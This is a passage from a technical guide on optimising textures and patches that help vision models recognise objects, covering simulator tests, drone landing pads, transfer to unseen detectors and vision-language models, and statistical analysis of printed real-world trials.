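Salman and colleagues optimised textures for four ImageNet classes: warplane, minibus, container ship and trailer truck. They used one downloaded mesh per class and backgrounds from ImageNet. They then moved the finished objects into a city in AirSim, a Microsoft simulator built on the Unreal game engine. AirSim's lighting and scenery differ from Mitsuba's, so the move was a mild distribution shift.

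Each object was tested at five random locations in the city. The camera was pointed at the object from every point of a 10 × 10 × 10 grid around each location, which gave 5,000 views per object. The test was repeated with simulated weather of increasing severity, although the textures had not been optimised for any weather.

The table compares each original surface with its optimised version, following the charts in Salman and colleagues' blog post.

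| Object | Result in fog and dust |
|---|---|
| Warplane | Optimised surface better at every severity |
| Minibus | Optimised surface much better at every severity |
| Trailer truck | Optimised surface better at every severity |
| Container ship | Original slightly better in mild weather, optimised surface better in severe weather |

The plain white warplane did worse than both the original and the one with the optimised surface. The paper describes the optimised objects as consistently better, but the ship is an exception.

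The paper's main text and appendix differ on some details. According to the main text, the team optimised the textures for ResNet-50 and tested them in snow and fog. According to the appendix, the test model was ResNet-18 and the weather was dust and fog. If both are right about the models, the textures also helped a network they were not designed for.

The 5,000 views make each average precise, but they all show the same mesh with the same texture. They provide good evidence about that warplane and much less about warplanes in general. The averages also don't show whether the failures cluster on one side.

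### Landing a simulated drone

In the landing test, the model had to estimate a landing pad's horizontal position relative to a drone instead of naming a class. Salman and colleagues placed a simulated drone at random points inside a cone above the pad, with its camera facing straight down. They collected 20,000 images labelled with the pad's true position, used 80% for training and kept the rest for evaluation.

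The network was a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. The team replaced its last layer with one that outputs the pad's x and y coordinates, and trained the whole network to minimise the squared error. They then kept the network fixed and optimised the pad's surface to reduce the same error.

During a landing, the drone repeats a short loop. It takes a picture, the network estimates the offset to the pad, and a controller turns the offset into a velocity:

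v = K_p · e + K_d · (de/dt) + K_i · ∫ e dt

Here e is the estimated offset and de/dt is the rate at which it changes. The team set K_p and K_d to 5 and K_i to zero, so the last term, which adds up past offsets, had no effect. If the pad is 2 metres to the right and the gap is closing at 0.5 metres per second, the command is 5 × 2 − 5 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres per second to the right.

The controller depends entirely on the network's estimate. If the network always places the pad 1 metre too far to the left, the drone will settle 1 metre to the left of the pad, because the estimated offset is zero there. If the estimate jumps between pictures, the velocity jumps too.

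The blog post gives the share of correct landings:

| Conditions | Standard pad | Optimised pad |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | 60% | 100% |
| Denser fog | Drone fails to land correctly | Over 70% |

Salman and colleagues add that the drone consistently took less time to land on the optimised pad, but they don't say how much less.

They also don't say how many landing attempts each percentage is based on, which makes the middle row hard to judge. If each pad had five attempts, the row would represent five successes against three. If the pads were equally good and two of the ten attempts failed, both failures would fall on the standard pad 22% of the time. With 20 attempts on each pad, a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance. The result in denser fog is stronger evidence because the gap is wider.

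The standard pad was grey and white, and the test included no brightly coloured pad or AprilTag. Salman and colleagues don't mention fog in the 20,000 training images, so a network trained on foggy images might have done better with the standard pad. Because the camera always looked straight down at a flat surface, the test provides little evidence about low approaches or textures wrapped around solid objects.

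### Why a position is harder to encode than a label

The landing test partly addresses the objection that an optimised pattern merely gives the model the label. A classifier's correct output for a landing pad is always "landing pad", so a pattern can help by pushing the output towards that label. In the landing test, the correct output is the pad's position relative to the drone, which changes from picture to picture, so a fixed pattern cannot help merely by pushing the output towards one answer.

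Suppose the pad is equally often 3 metres to the left, directly below and 3 metres to the right, so the correct answers are −3, 0 and 3. If a pattern pushed the network towards one fixed answer, the best such answer would be 0, with an average squared error of (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. The error can only be lower if the network's output depends on where the pattern appears in the image, so the optimised pad must have made its position easier for the network to estimate.

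The rest of the objection still stands. The network may be locating the pattern rather than the pad, much as a tag reader locates a tag.

### Surfaces that help with pose

Many robots need an object's full pose, meaning its three coordinates and three angles. A plain object may not show enough detail to determine it. A plain sphere is an extreme case because it looks the same however it turns. *A Texture-Based Simulation Framework for Pose Estimation* (Shen, Kong et al., 2025) compared six hand-designed textures for spheres. The table gives the average error in estimated angle on rendered test images.

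| Complexity of the texture | Black and white | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.05° | 1.32° |
| Medium | 1.04° | 1.01° |
| High | 0.76° | 0.73° |

Complex patterns worked best, and colour helped only when the pattern was fairly complex. Shen and colleagues report that the best texture reduced errors by 64.8%, but that figure matches their validation images, where the error fell from 1.18 to 0.42 degrees. On the test images, the errors for the same two textures differ by about 30%. With 3D-printed spheres, the average error was around 3 degrees and the largest was 15. Moving from rendered images to real ones added more error than choosing the worst of the six textures.

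In *Texture Optimization for 6 DoF Pose Estimation*, a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, 4PiR2 trained an object's texture together with the network that estimates its pose, and the result outperformed the thesis's hand-designed textures. One network generated the texture, a differentiable renderer drew the object, and a second network estimated its pose, so the same error signal could improve both the texture and the estimate. This approach suits a factory that controls both its parts and its software, but it can't be used when the vision model is fixed.

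A designer often can't repaint the whole object. *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers* (2021) compared full and partial textures on a model of a car. When the algorithm could repaint everything, it tended to restore high-level features lost with the original surface. When features such as the windows and tyres stayed in place, its patterns looked more like noise. The designer can protect a lens, a warning label or a company logo by setting the gradient to zero for the cells that cover it.

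All these designs change only an object's colours. Differentiable renderers can also adjust its shape and material, but shape is harder to optimise. Changing a cell's colour changes a pixel smoothly, but moving an edge can switch a pixel abruptly from background to object, which leaves no useful gradient. Renderers need special methods to smooth this jump. A factory part's shape also usually has to serve its function, so its surface is easier to change.

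### Choosing a simulator

The best simulators for weather and scenery usually provide no gradients. *UNDREAM* (2025) contrasts game engines such as Unreal, which offer realistic scenes, with differentiable renderers such as Mitsuba and PyTorch3D, which lack complex weather and take expertise to set up. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* reports that images from differentiable renderers still look far from real.

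One solution is to combine a simulator with a differentiable renderer. *Tex3D* (2026), which also attacks robot policies, uses a robot simulator to draw the surroundings and nvdiffrast to draw the object. At every step, the simulator passes the object's pose, the camera position and the lighting to nvdiffrast, so the object fits the scene when it is pasted in. *Beyond the Patch* divides the rendering in a similar way. *UNDREAM* is instead a framework that links gradient-based optimisation to a realistic 3D environment. These systems come from attack research, but a designer can use the same setup to lower the loss.

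For a landing pad in fog, a simpler setup may be enough. A renderer can output the distance to each point in the image, so the designer can use the formula from the first section to add the fog after rendering.

The designer should test the optimised surface on images from a different renderer than the one used for optimisation. A texture can depend on details of one renderer's lighting or edges, and a test in the same renderer would not reveal this. The designer should also test the original surface in the same way, because switching renderers may change the model's accuracy on that too.

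## Designing for models the designer cannot inspect

A road authority decides what its signs look like, and a pedestrian can choose a raincoat, but the models that have to recognise them belong to many companies. These companies rarely publish their networks and can replace them overnight with a software update, so the designer has no gradients for them. Designers usually optimise the pattern on public models instead and rely on transfer, which is how far a pattern optimised on one model helps another.

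### How a helpful pattern becomes harmful

A pattern optimised for one model can make an unknown model perform worse. The four-pixel classifier from the first section has weights of 4, −3, −2 and 1 and subtracts 0.7. Suppose another company's classifier has weights of 1, −2, 4 and −3 and subtracts 2.2. Both give the plain landing pad a score of 0.3, but the second relies mostly on the third pixel, which shows a white marking. The pattern optimised for the first classifier darkens that marking, which lowers the second classifier's score.

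| Surface | Pixel values | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.3 (57%) | 0.3 (57%) |
| Optimised for the first | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 | 1.3 (79%) | −0.1 (48%) |
| Optimised for both | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.7 (67%) | 1.3 (79%) |

The last pattern follows the average of the two gradients. It brightens both markings and darkens the grey surface, so in this case the compromise is higher contrast. The first classifier gains less from it than from its own pattern.

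Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, measured the same effect in real networks. They used the method of Salman and colleagues to optimise patches on one network at a time, then tested three other networks on CIFAR-10 images, each with the patch for its class. The table gives accuracy without any corruption.

| Network tested | No patch | Patch from VGG-16 | Patch from ResNet-50 | Patch from ShuffleNetV2 | Patch from MobileNetV3 |
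|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 92.67% | 99.60% | 64.21% | 56.12% | 68.57% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.65% | 81.07% | 99.23% | 87.79% | 84.45% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 92.33% | 66.32% | 77.35% | 99.56% | 71.76% |
| MobileNetV3 | 93.65% | 69.58% | 67.92% | 69.48% | 99.93% |

Every set of patches raised the accuracy of its own network and lowered that of the other three by an average of 21 percentage points. The patches transferred no better to other networks when the images were corrupted. Patches designed with VGG-16 raised VGG-16's accuracy on these images from 54.67% to 94.93% but cut ResNet-50's from 51.51% to 37.15%.

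Wang and colleagues also designed their own kind of patch, which lowered accuracy less. When they optimised it on VGG-16 alone, ResNet-50 scored 84.03% on clean images, more than 10 points below its score with no patch. The average loss across the twelve mismatched pairs was 16 points. On corrupted images, only one of the twelve pairs did better with the patch than without it.

The patches covered about a fifth of the image and may have lowered accuracy partly by hiding what was underneath, regardless of their pattern. The paper's main comparisons don't include a blank patch of the same size, so a designer who repeats the test should add one.

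### The losses behind a defensive patch

Wang and colleagues' patch is a frame around the object, like the border of a road sign, so people can still read the sign's face. The method has four steps:

1. Start with a plain frame and nothing inside it. Show the empty frame to a trained network, VGG-19, and adjust it to minimise the cross-entropy loss for the intended class. This class-pattern loss needs no photographs.
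2. Make one copy of the frame for each of four networks. Optimise each copy on training images of the class, as for an ordinary patch.
3. Adjust the shared frame so that images carrying it have similar correlations to images carrying each of the four copies.
4. Return to the second step, starting from the new shared frame, for up to 20 rounds.

The third step uses a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each part of an image goes with every other part. The paper defines it, and the loss that uses it, as follows:

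G_pq(I) = Σ_c I_pc · I_qc

L_c = (1/N) · Σ_i ‖G(x ⊕ δ) − G(x ⊕ δ_i)‖²

I_pc is the value of colour channel c at position p in image I, x ⊕ δ is the image x with the shared frame, δ_i is network i's copy of the frame, and N is the number of networks. For example, two reddish pixels with values (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) give an entry of 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.75, while the first pixel and a blue one with values (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) give 0.19. Gram matrices are often computed from a network's internal features, but this formula uses the image's pixel values. As written, the four networks therefore affect the third step only through their copies of the frame.

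Wang and colleagues reason that different networks recognise the overall structure of a class in similar ways, so a frame that captures this structure should transfer better than one full of local detail. The table compares their four-network frame with a patch that minimises the average loss of the same four networks.

| Network | Clean: no patch | Clean: average loss | Clean: defensive patch | Corrupted: no patch | Corrupted: average loss | Corrupted: defensive patch |
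|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 92.67% | 88.57% | 99.27% | 54.67% | 70.36% | 91.02% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.65% | 95.51% | 98.82% | 51.51% | 62.55% | 76.04% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 92.33% | 82.00% | 99.02% | 49.71% | 54.48% | 83.26% |
| MobileNetV3 | 93.65% | 73.14% | 99.68% | 52.04% | 36.38% | 87.37% |

One of the paper's two main tables switches the unpatched figures that the other gives for ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV3. The differences are below 2.5 points and don't affect the comparison.

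The four networks in the table are the same four that the team used to optimise the frame, so the results show only that one design can serve several models known in advance. Wang and colleagues state that using more networks also improved results on networks left out of the optimisation, but neither the paper nor its submitted draft gives figures for this.

The average-loss patch might also have done much better in this comparison if its optimization had been better tuned. It lowered clean accuracy on three of the networks whose loss it was meant to reduce, and MobileNetV3 lost 20 points. The defensive patch scored at least 98.8% on all four, so a good shared design probably existed and the averaging run failed to find it.

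The team removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In the test below, they optimised patches on ResNet-50 alone, then used corrupted images to evaluate them on the other three networks.

| Losses used | VGG-16 | ShuffleNetV2 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 54.67% | 49.71% | 52.04% |
| Ordinary loss | 27.99% | 32.37% | 27.31% |
| Ordinary and correlation losses | 34.51% | 43.03% | 30.19% |
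| Ordinary, correlation and class-pattern losses | 46.85% | 50.35% | 45.86% |

The correlation loss, which was meant to improve transfer, added about 7 points on average. The class-pattern loss added another 12, possibly because the class-pattern step uses VGG-19, so the full method draws on two networks even when it nominally uses one. The full method still only brought ShuffleNetV2 back to about its unpatched accuracy and left the other two models below theirs.

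The class-pattern loss is risky for road signs because it trains an empty frame to look like a member of the class. A model might mistake a frame left on a bare post for a stop sign. A designer who uses this loss should check for that error by photographing the frame on its own, as in the earlier test of the patch on a blank board.

### Alternating between two detectors

Cars need detectors, which must also locate the object. Si and colleagues, whose patches for Faster R-CNN appeared earlier, had this case in mind. Their example is a pedestrian in a patched raincoat who meets cars from several companies. They minimise a detection loss with two parts:

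J = J_loc + J_conf

J_loc measures how far the predicted boxes are from the correct ones, and J_conf rises when the detector gives the object's class low confidence. Si and colleagues expect helpful patches to transfer less easily than attacks, because a helpful patch has to lower both values, while an attack can succeed by raising either one.

At each step, the algorithm pastes the same patch onto every object of the class in an image, then makes the same sign-based update as the patch algorithm described earlier. If two people stand close together and one patch covers part of the other, only the visible parts contribute to the gradient.

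On Faster R-CNN, the frost-trained patches described earlier mostly helped with objects that appeared large in the image. They raised average precision in frost from 26.8 to 35.9 for large objects but only from 0.6 to 2.2 for small ones. The patches would therefore improve detection of a distant pedestrian much less than of one close to the car. Across objects of all sizes, the mean of the category results rose from 14.6 to 18.4 on SSD, a simpler and faster detector, and from 14.0 to 22.0 on Faster R-CNN.

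All these gains are on the detector used to make the patch. A patch made with Faster R-CNN did not work well on SSD, and vice versa. Patches from Faster R-CNN gave small but consistent gains in recall on three detectors not used in the optimisation (FCOS, RetinaNet and YOLOv5), while patches from SSD transferred much worse.

The remedy was to alternate updates between Faster R-CNN and SSD. Each update uses only the sign of the gradient, so a colour value moves steadily in one direction if both detectors' gradients have the same sign. If the signs differ, the second update roughly cancels the first. With the two four-pixel classifiers above and a step of 0.05, one update from each brightens the first pixel to 0.9 and darkens the second to 0.2, but returns the other two to their starting values. Both scores rise from 0.3, one to 1.0 and the other to 0.6. Larger gradients don't give either model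 more influence, as they could if the designer averaged the losses.

The patches made this way worked on both detectors and improved results on all three unseen ones. Si and colleagues present these results as charts, so the exact gains are hard to compare. Their test is still better evidence of transfer than Wang and colleagues' four-network test, because it includes models the designers did not use.

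This test is fairly mild, however. The three unseen detectors are convolutional networks from 2020 or earlier, and their standard versions were trained on COCO, the same image collection that Si and colleagues used for the patches. A car maker's detector may have a different structure and be trained on private road footage.

Patches could also interfere with the detection of unpatched pedestrians. Si and colleagues found no average loss in performance from their patches, but they call for more realistic tests for such interference. A road authority would need those results before recommending patched clothing, since most people on the street would not be wearing it.

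### Transformers and vision-language models

*AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on pedestrian detectors, measured how often a patch made for one detector also fooled others. A patch made for YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time on YOLOv2, an older member of the same family. Patches made for YOLO detectors succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time on Faster R-CNN, which is outside that family.

Transfer also depended on direction. Patches from a transformer detector, D-DETR, succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO models, but patches from YOLO models succeeded on D-DETR only 16% to 62% of the time. Helpful patches may behave differently, but these results are still a good reason to include a transformer among the models used for optimisation and to avoid counting two versions of YOLO as independent tests.

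Some evidence comes from patterns designed to help vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. In *Exploring the Transferability of Visual Prompting for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) optimised a frame 30 pixels wide that went around every image. They shrank each photograph to fit inside the frame, so none of it was covered. The frame could not reveal the answer because it was the same for every class.

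An ordinary frame optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised that model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.35% to 92.40% but lowered the accuracy of four of the other five models. Hidden pixels therefore can't fully explain harmful transfer, although shrinking the photograph may have had some effect.

Zhang and colleagues found that the frame greatly changed the features that other models computed, mixing up images of different classes. They added two terms to the loss. One penalises the frame for changing the image's features:

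L_FCA = ½ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here f is the model's image encoder, x the plain image and x′ the framed one. The other term rewards the frame when CLIP scores the framed image as a good match for a written description of its content. The team also optimised frames on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP together by averaging their losses. The table gives results for the four models the team never used for optimisation.

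| Frame | BLIP2 | VPGTrans | BLIVA | VisualGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.41% | 84.63% | 89.23% | 91.81% |
| One model, ordinary loss | 78.58% | 85.82% | 78.85% | 81.29% |
| One model, full method | 91.69% | 88.70% | 87.48% | 87.53% |
| Two models, ordinary loss | 91.91% | 88.84% | 92.00% | 81.43% |
| Two models, full method | 95.46% | 92.92% | 96.20% | 92.06% |

Even with the ordinary loss function, adding a second model turned two declines into gains, so simple averaging can work. Only the full method with two models helped all four models, and VisualGLM gained just 0.25 points. The full method also includes a more stable way of updating the frame, so the two extra terms don't account for the whole improvement. In separate tests of the terms with MiniGPT-4, the feature penalty provided nearly all of their benefit on CIFAR-10.

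The same two-model method did not help on every task. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, it lowered BLIP2's score from 95.03% to 91.54%. The six models also have closely related image encoders, so unrelated models might differ more.

Later results are similar. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) searched for image edits that help vision-language models with simple visual puzzles, and found that edits rarely carried over from one model to another. Splitting an image into three overlapping pieces helped Claude Sonnet 4.0 more than another edit did, but the other edit worked better for GPT-4o. Both models are now well behind the newest ones.

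A parallel result with text prompts suggests that a stronger model is not necessarily safer from harmful transfer. In *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026), gradient-optimised wording raised a small CLIP model's accuracy from 55.98% to 61.09% but lowered a larger CLIP model's accuracy from 71.07% to 53.02%.

### Choosing a pattern for unknown models

The safest approach is to treat every pattern as potentially harmful until it has passed tests on models that had no part in its design. For a road sign or a jacket, the designer could proceed as follows:

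1. Collect public models that differ in structure and training data. For detectors, these should include a one-stage network such as YOLO, a two-stage network such as Faster R-CNN and a transformer.
2. Set some of them aside before optimising anything. A held-out model should not be a close relative of one used for optimisation.
3. Optimise the pattern on the remaining models, by alternating updates or averaging losses. Track each model's accuracy separately, because a good average can hide a model that is getting worse.
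4. Test the plain object, the object with a blank patch and the object with the pattern on the held-out models, in clear conditions and under each expected shift.
5. Reject the pattern if it lowers any held-out model's accuracy in clear conditions.

Attack research has used this kind of test before. Brown and colleagues optimised a patch on four ImageNet networks and tested it on a fifth. The patch also had some effect on a commercial phone app that they couldn't inspect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. A small patch designed to help may likewise do little for an unknown model, even if it does no harm.

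The fifth step is strict because better detection by one car does not help a pedestrian whom another car fails to detect. It would rule out every single-network patch in Wang and colleagues' table, as well as Zhang and colleagues' two-model frame with the ordinary loss, which helped three unseen models but lowered VisualGLM's score by 10 points.

A small drop in accuracy can be due to chance, so the designer should compare the same scenes with and without the pattern. Suppose that, in 1,000 pairs of photographs, the model recognises 30 objects only without the pattern and 12 only with it. The pattern then lowers accuracy by 1.8 points. The standard error of that drop is about √(30 + 12) / 1,000, or 0.65 points, so the drop is probably real. If the counts were 12 and 10, the result would be inconclusive, and the designer would need more photographs before approving the pattern.

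Passing tests on a few models gives limited assurance. A pattern that harms a third of all models would still pass three independent tests about 30% of the time, and ten tests about 2% of the time. Public models also tend to share training images, so their results are not fully independent. If the designer keeps revising a pattern until it passes, the held-out models have in effect become part of the optimisation, and the final version needs to be tested on a new model.

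The designer should then ask the companies concerned to test the pattern on their own systems, and to repeat the tests after major software updates. Before any wider use, the designer should also print the pattern and test it on real objects, as both Wang and colleagues and Si and colleagues did with their patches.

If no pattern passes, the object should keep its standard appearance. A road authority could instead change the standard for everyone and give companies time to retrain. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, optimised the symbols and colours of seven traffic signs together with the network that reads them. Accuracy on ordinary simulated images rose from 87.84% to 93.47% for a ResNet-18 trained to resist small digital attacks, and people recognised the new signs almost as well as the old ones. The team optimised the signs separately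 for each kind of network, so an authority would still have to find one design that suits them all.

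## Testing a printed design on real objects

In software tests, the model receives a pattern much as the optimiser computed it. On a real object, ink, light, dirt and the camera all change the pattern before it reaches the model. Measuring how much of the improvement remains requires testing the model on photographs of the printed design.

### What changes between the screen and the object

A screen emits light, while a print only reflects light. Printers can't reproduce many of the saturated colours on a screen, so their software substitutes duller ones. A print also has less contrast than a screen, because black ink reflects a little light and white paper absorbs a little.

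In the four-pixel example from the first section, the redesigned pad (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4) gave "pad" a probability of 79%. If printing compresses the range from 0–1 to 0.05–0.85, the values become 0.77, 0.21, 0.61 and 0.37, and the probability falls to 71%. If glare then turns the second pixel white, the score drops to −1.5 and the probability to 19%.

Glare can also hide small details. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) describes how bright areas of reflective sign foil can seem to spread over parts of the darker areas next to them. A matt finish and larger shapes reduce this risk.

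Creases and curves tilt some parts of a pattern away from the camera and hide others, which matters most on clothing. Dirt and obstructions also cover parts of the pattern. *RED* (2024) redesigned road signs so that each small area helps to identify the sign, then tested them digitally and physically with attack patches or stickers added. The physical results were within 1 percentage point of the digital ones in 12 of 14 comparisons, and the largest gap was 2 points. Printing therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy much, at least for a design that still works when partly covered.

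The camera also alters the image by adjusting exposure and colour balance to suit the whole scene, sharpening edges and compressing the file. A large pale patch can make the camera darken the rest of the object, so adding a patch may change pixels that the patch doesn't cover.

Viewing angle is a common source of error in software tests. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of predicting when a printed attack patch would work. The usual shortcut warps a flat patch and pastes it onto a picture, while the other method places the patch in a 3D reconstruction of the real scene, built from photographs. Across seven scenes, the overall success rates from the shortcut were 93.54% consistent with those from real photographs, compared with 99.30% for the reconstruction. Despite its high overall consistency, the shortcut could be badly wrong in close views from the side. It could predict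 a high success rate where the real patch almost never worked, because a pasted patch can keep its front-facing appearance. A patch designed to help a model has the same geometry, so pasting could also overstate how well it works in these views.

Yuan and Zhang use the term "operational envelope" for the set of viewing conditions in which a patch works. They estimate it by sampling many views and reporting success for each range of conditions. Their attack patches often failed outside a narrow range around the original view. Varying the geometry during optimisation widened that range, whereas penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes mainly affected how printable and smooth the patches were. So if a landing pad works only from overhead, optimising it for more angles is a better first step than improving the print quality.

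### A trial protocol

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) says that real-world tests of attack patches are usually limited and qualitative. That study displayed its patches on screens to control their position, size and angle, and used cardboard cut-outs of people to control the pose. Cut-outs would also work well for testing a jacket, but showing the design on a screen wouldn't reveal problems with ink or fabric.

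A trial of the landing pad could follow these steps:

1. Fix the pattern, the model and the confidence threshold before taking any pictures.
2. Choose the camera positions in advance, for example 30 drawn at random from the expected range. Include close views from low angles.
3. Prepare three surfaces: the plain pad, the pad with a plain sticker and the pad with the design. The sticker should have the same size, material and finish as the design.
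4. At each position, photograph all three surfaces within a few minutes, in random order and without moving the camera.
5. Repeat the set with at least two cameras, including the one the drone will carry, and at three light levels from dusk to full sun.
6. Run the model on every picture and record each result by position, camera and light level.

The test produces 540 photographs. Choosing the positions in advance stops the tester from favouring views that suit the design, and photographing in random order stops changes in light, such as from a passing cloud, from repeatedly affecting the same surface. If the plain sticker helps as much as the design, the pattern adds no benefit.

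When a design fails, two tests can help find the cause. The designer can paste the digital pattern onto photographs of the plain pad, and photograph the print flat and face-on. If only the digital version works, the problem is probably the printer, the lighting or the camera. If the print works face-on but not from the side, it is probably the viewing angle or glare.

### Four household objects in 18 poses

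Salman and colleagues tested a toy racing car, a toy warplane, a coffee pot and an eggnog container. They took the patch for each object's class from their ImageNet tests and printed it, with no extra preparation, at 250% scale on an ordinary inkjet printer. They attached it to the top of the object with clear tape. They photographed each object with a phone from 18 positions, once with the patch and once without at each position. They then ran a standard ResNet-18 on all the pictures.

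Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of pictures out of 18. The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence is for each object.

| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch | Range of possible p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 4 (22%) | 15 (83%) | 0.001 to 0.013 |
| Eggnog container | 4 (22%) | 8 (44%) | 0.13 to 0.39 |
| Coffee pot | 7 (39%) | 10 (56%) | 0.25 to 0.63 |
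| Warplane | 12 (67%) | 15 (83%) | 0.25 to 0.51 |

The p-values come from an exact paired test, also called McNemar's exact test, which counts only the poses where the patch changed the result. Let b be the number of poses that went from wrong to right and c the number that went from right to wrong, with b larger than c. If the patch had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven:

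p = 2 · P(at least b heads in b + c tosses)

For the coffee pot, b − c is 3. If no pose got worse, b is 3 and c is 0, so p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. A patch with no effect would produce a split this uneven a quarter of the time. If one pose got worse, four must have improved, and p rises to 0.38. The paper gives only totals, so the exact p is unknown, but it is at least 0.25.

With the patch, the model classified the racing car correctly in 11 more poses. If no pose got worse, p is about 0.001. At most three can have got worse, because the model was wrong in only three pictures with the patch. If three did, 14 improved and p is 0.013, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. A figure caption in the paper gives the car's accuracy without the patch as 27% instead of 22%. That is close to five correct pictures and would raise the largest possible p-value to only 0.02.

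The trial is therefore good evidence that the patch helped with this toy car, but the results for the other three objects could each be due to chance. Across those three, the number of correct pictures rose from 23 to 33 out of 54. The p-value for that gain could be anywhere from 0.002 to about 0.14, depending on how many poses got worse, which pose-by-pose results would show.

The 18 pictures also involve only one car, one print and one phone, so we can't tell from them how much the gain varies between cars. The test didn't include a plain sticker for comparison, though just covering part of a toy car seems unlikely to have produced such a large gain.

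The same test can be used to estimate how many pairs a trial needs. If a design corrects the model's prediction on 20% of the poses and causes an error on another 5%, a trial needs about 100 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05. With 18 pairs, a trial is likely to detect only a very large effect.

### Three road signs on a campus

Wang and colleagues tested their defensive patch, the frame that surrounds a sign, on three real signs: a speed limit of 20, no entry, and go straight or left. They photographed each sign bare, with an ordinary patch made by the method of Salman and colleagues, and with their own patch. They did this in four conditions: normal, snow, changed brightness, and with an attack patch stuck on the sign. For each sign, version and condition, they took nine pictures from three distances and three directions, for 324 in total. A ResNet model then classified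 the pictures.

The paper reports accuracy for each sign and condition separately, so every percentage rests on nine pictures and one picture is worth 11 points. Adding up the three signs gives the number of correct pictures out of 27 in each condition:

| Condition | Bare sign | Ordinary patch | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | 14 | 19 |
| Snow | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| Brightness | 13 | 12 | 19 |
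| Attack patch | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| All 108 pictures | 51 (47%) | 46 (43%) | 75 (69%) |

The defensive patch did better than the bare sign for every sign in every condition, although in six of the twelve comparisons the difference was one picture. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 26.86%, which matches the gap between their patch and the ordinary one. The gain over the bare signs was 22 percentage points, which is the more relevant figure for a road authority because it would be replacing bare signs. Excluding the attack condition, accuracy rose from 53% to 72%.

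The overall gain is probably not due to chance. Even assuming the largest possible number of pictures got worse, the paired test gives a p-value of about 0.01. But the test treats the 108 pairs as independent, although they show only three signs.

The model got five fewer pictures right when the signs carried the ordinary patch than when they were bare. The difference is small, but a pattern meant to help may not help once printed.

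The trial is limited evidence about driving. All the pictures were taken within 1 metre of the sign, while a car has to recognise it from tens of metres away, when the frame may be only a few pixels wide. The patches were also based on GTSRB, a collection of German road-sign photographs. The model classified the bare signs correctly only 59% of the time in ordinary conditions, perhaps because the campus signs differed from German ones. A model trained on the local signs might leave less room for the patches to improve accuracy. The paper's main text doesn't explain how the team produced the snow, so the snow result is weak evidence about real snowfall.

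### Real objects under software frost

Si and colleagues filmed a cup, a person, a bottle and a laptop in four environments, with and without a printed patch, and kept each object's movements as similar as possible. Each video gave about 100 frames. They counted a frame as correct only if the detector was confident and placed its box accurately. The poses included sitting and jumping jacks, and some patches appeared at very steep angles.

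The team used printed patches but added the frost in software, with the same ImageNet-C effect they had used to optimise the patches. The table gives accuracy without and with the patch, averaged over the four environments.

| Object | Faster R-CNN, frost | Faster R-CNN, clear | SSD, frost | SSD, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 5% → 36% | 97% → 97% | 4% → 21% | 92% → 93% |
| Person | 57% → 75% | 92% → 93% | 35% → 56% | 69% → 75% |
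| Bottle | 35% → 76% | 100% → 100% | 8% → 51% | 65% → 83% |
| Laptop | 10% → 37% | 99% → 99% | 11% → 49% | 98% → 100% |

Under frost, the patches raised accuracy by an average of about 29 points for Faster R-CNN and 30 for SSD. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 32 comparisons and was already 100% in the other. The patches kept working after printing and filming. However, the frost was added in software, which doesn't reproduce how real frost on a lens blurs and bends light. Si and colleagues say that future work should establish whether the patches help with natural shifts.

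Only the clear videos gave the detector input that came entirely from a real camera. Faster R-CNN was already right 97% of the time without a patch, so it had little room to improve. SSD's average accuracy rose from 81% to 88% with a patch, and the largest gain was for bottles.

Two clear-weather results were worse with the patch. In one environment, Faster R-CNN's accuracy for the cup fell from 100% to 89.5%, and in another, SSD's accuracy for the person fell from 68% to 64%. These percentages fit totals of 19 and 25 frames, so the drops may be only two frames and one frame. They are too small to show that the patch did harm, but a designer who found such a drop should film that environment again.

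Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so treating hundreds of them as separate samples can overstate the precision of a result. It is safer to treat each video as one sample in a statistical test. With one pair of videos in each of four environments, even an improvement in all four gives a p-value of 0.125 for a single object and detector, so the evidence here comes mainly from consistency across objects. Without a patch, Faster R-CNN's accuracy for the person under frost ranged from 25% to 100% depending on the environment. A designer with a fixed budget should therefore film in more places before filming for longer in each.

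### Checks before use

A design that passes the main trial may still cause trouble in daily use, for example if the pattern ends up on the wrong object. For a factory part, the tester can put the "bracket" sticker on a hinge, an empty tray and a cracked bracket, and photograph each with and without the sticker. The design fails if the sticker makes the model label the hinge a bracket, makes a robot reach for a part that isn't there, or makes an inspection model miss the crack.

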